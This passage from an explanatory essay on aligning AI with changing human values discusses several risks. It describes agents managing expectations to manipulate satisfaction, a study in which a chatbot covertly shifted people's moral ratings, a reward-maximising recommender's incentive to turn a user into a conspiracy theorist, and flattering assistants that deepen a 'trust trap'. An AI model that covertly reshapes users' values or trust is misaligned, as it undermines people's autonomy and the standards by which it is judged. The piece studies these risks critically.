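Satisfaction is a risky target because, as the researchers emphasise, it depends on expectations. They suggest that an agent might sometimes exceed low expectations to create a pleasant surprise. Suppose Biel's agent tells Ana that he will reach the school at 5:00, and he arrives at 5:05. If it had said 5:20 and he had arrived at 5:10, she might have been happier, although her son would have waited longer. Tsoi and colleagues call this problem *influential inseparability*, meaning that an agent that can improve a person's state of mind can use the same means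 to manipulate her. They argue that modelling this influence openly makes safeguards possible, such as a limit on how fast an agent may change someone's trust. However, such a limit wouldn't stop an agent from building up unjustified trust over a year.

*SPEAR* offers a better standard for this case, which is whether people's expectations and reliance match what the system can do. By that standard, Ana's low expectation of Biel is a fault even if it leaves her satisfied.

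The evidence for coadaptive alignment is still slight. In a preliminary study, students took turns driving a four-legged Spot robot by remote control, and the researchers told each driver to steer either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instruction rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instruction at 0.69, compared with 0.78 for the drivers, who did know it. This shows that people can tell from a robot's movements how well it is navigating. However, no agent in the study adapted to anyone, and the researchers measured judgements of competence rather than values.

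Other researchers have tested agents that do adapt. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, trained agents in levels, with each level trained against adaptive agents from the level below. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, these agents did better than standard methods when paired with adaptive partners they hadn't met before. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, built a helper that sees its partner's actions but not the partner's objective. It consistently converged in their experiments. Both methods could help Biel's agent fit in with his habits, but neither would help it learn which habits he wanted to keep.

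### When AI changes the values it is judged by

Imagine AI agents arrange nearly all of uHelp's jobs for two years. At the start, members think it rude to send a program to ask for a favour. By the end, they expect it and rate the agents highly. The agents now meet the community's standards, but partly because they have changed them. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*, where a system's actions influence the preferences and values that people later use to judge it.

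Several experiments suggest that AI systems can have this kind of influence on individuals. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral arguments. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

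| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted for two weeks, but there is no good evidence that they grew, because the differences between the last two columns were not statistically significant. One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people repeat them. The neutral ratings started near the middle, so they couldn't show much of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, they also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but asking participants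 directly would be stronger evidence. Participants' views on punishment changed less consistently than their moral ratings.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises experiments in which AI changed people's views. Writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was debating (Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months (Costello and colleagues, 2024). These experiments studied individuals, mostly with systems designed to persuade or to favour one side. They make performative target shift plausible, but they don't show that ordinary assistants have changed a community's norms.

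An assistant could also learn to change people without being told to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees scores −100 by his present preferences, but it changes those preferences, so each later one scores 100. Over ten rounds the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system that maximises this total will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. According to the paper, recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have a similar incentive.

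### Which changes are legitimate?

Judging the system by Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them when the system first learns his preferences, the system will keep supplying conspiracy theories and make it harder for him to change his mind. Judging by his final preferences is no better, since it rewards the system for making him easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found that all of them either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or were so restrictive that in many situations the system could do nothing.

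They also show that the numbers alone can't determine whether the influence is acceptable. Suppose the assistant persuades Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and later loves. The scores could be the same as before, yet many people would approve of the influence. The difference must lie in what he came to value or in how the assistant changed his mind.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They also give weight to what people want their preferences to be and how they want them to change. For example, Bob may hate running but wish he liked it, which gives an assistant some permission to encourage him. He is unlikely to wish he believed in conspiracies, so the assistant probably has no such permission to encourage those beliefs.

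*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a test of this kind to real conversations with chatbots. It doesn't count a user's changed view as a distortion of her values if she has thought it over and feels that it is her own. It also doesn't count cases where a chatbot helps her put into words a value she already held, or where her view changes because the chatbot corrected a factual mistake. On this test, talking someone out of a conspiracy theory with accurate evidence can be legitimate. Secretly pushing people towards whichever moral view they don't hold, as Teng and colleagues' chatbot did, is much harder to defend outside an experiment.

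The test relies heavily on the user's own sense that a view is hers, and a skilful persuader could create that feeling. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes how an AI could cause a deeper problem by changing people's idea of what manipulation is, so that they accept covert influence as ordinary persuasion. Approval after the fact is therefore weak evidence of legitimacy, and consent beforehand is better. Ana could allow her agent to remind her of her own reasons for trusting someone but forbid it to argue for a particular volunteer. She couldn't foresee every kind of influence, though, so she would also need a way to check the agent's influence later.

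For a whole community, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, which doesn't require everyone to share the same values. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but replies that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. AI could influence that judgement too. A fair process still has a practical advantage, because outsiders can check whether everyone had a vote and whether anyone hid information, even if they can't tell whose values are authentic.

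### The danger of freezing today's values

A cautious designer might try to avoid the whole problem by having assistants stick to the values people hold now. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models what could go wrong. Each person has an assistant with a picture of her values, and that picture is always somewhat out of date. At each step, her values and the picture change as follows:

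change in her values = a × (assistant's picture − her values) + w × (values that suit current conditions − her values)

change in the picture = r × (her values − assistant's picture)

Here *a* is the assistant's influence on her, *w* is how fast she learns from experience, and *r* is how fast the assistant updates. If conditions change at a steady rate, she ends up behind them by a fixed number of steps:

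lag = (a + r) ÷ (r × w)

With the model's default learning speed of w = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Assistant's influence (a) | Assistant's updating speed (r) | Person's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 30 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 50 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 130 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 42 steps |

In the first three rows, the assistant is always ten steps behind the person, no matter how far both have fallen behind the world. She decides how much to use it based on how well it matches her, so she has no reason to trust it less. The paper calls this a *trust trap*. A flattering assistant makes the trap worse by hiding even the small mismatch that remains.

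The paper calls *a* "alignment strength", though it acknowledges that the term is unusual and that *a* could be seen as a type of AI influence. So its proof that more alignment strength always increases the total error in this setting does not show that alignment is harmful. The lag follows from the designers' assumption that the assistant pulls people towards their past values. They tested the model in simulations, without data from people.

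Another assumption of the model is that the best values are those that suit current conditions. By that standard, a neighbour who went on helping the shunned families would count as badly adapted. But lag can protect a community from a bad change as well as delay a good one, and the paper concedes that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral necessity.

Faster updating reduces the lag, as the last row shows, but it has drawbacks that the formula omits. An assistant that quickly adopts every change will also adopt the random variation that Keswani and colleagues found, along with any change that a persuasive chatbot recently caused.

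Philosophers have argued against freezing preferences on other grounds. L. A. Paul (2014) holds that some experiences transform people. An assistant that keeps a person to her present values may therefore prevent such experiences. Richard Pettigrew (2019) proposes that a rational choice should give some weight to the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. This resembles combining the values of several people, except that an AI can influence who the future self will be. An AI that gives the future self's values a lot of weight may get credit for satisfying wishes it created.

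A community can at least make change easier to notice. uHelp's members could write down why they adopted the two-hour wait and let the rule expire after a year unless they renew it. They could also discuss the rule without their agents, and ask neighbours who have never used an agent what they think. If members drop the rule because few of them are home in the evenings any more, the original members could have understood that reason. But if nobody can say why the wait once seemed important, the members may just have got used to the agents.
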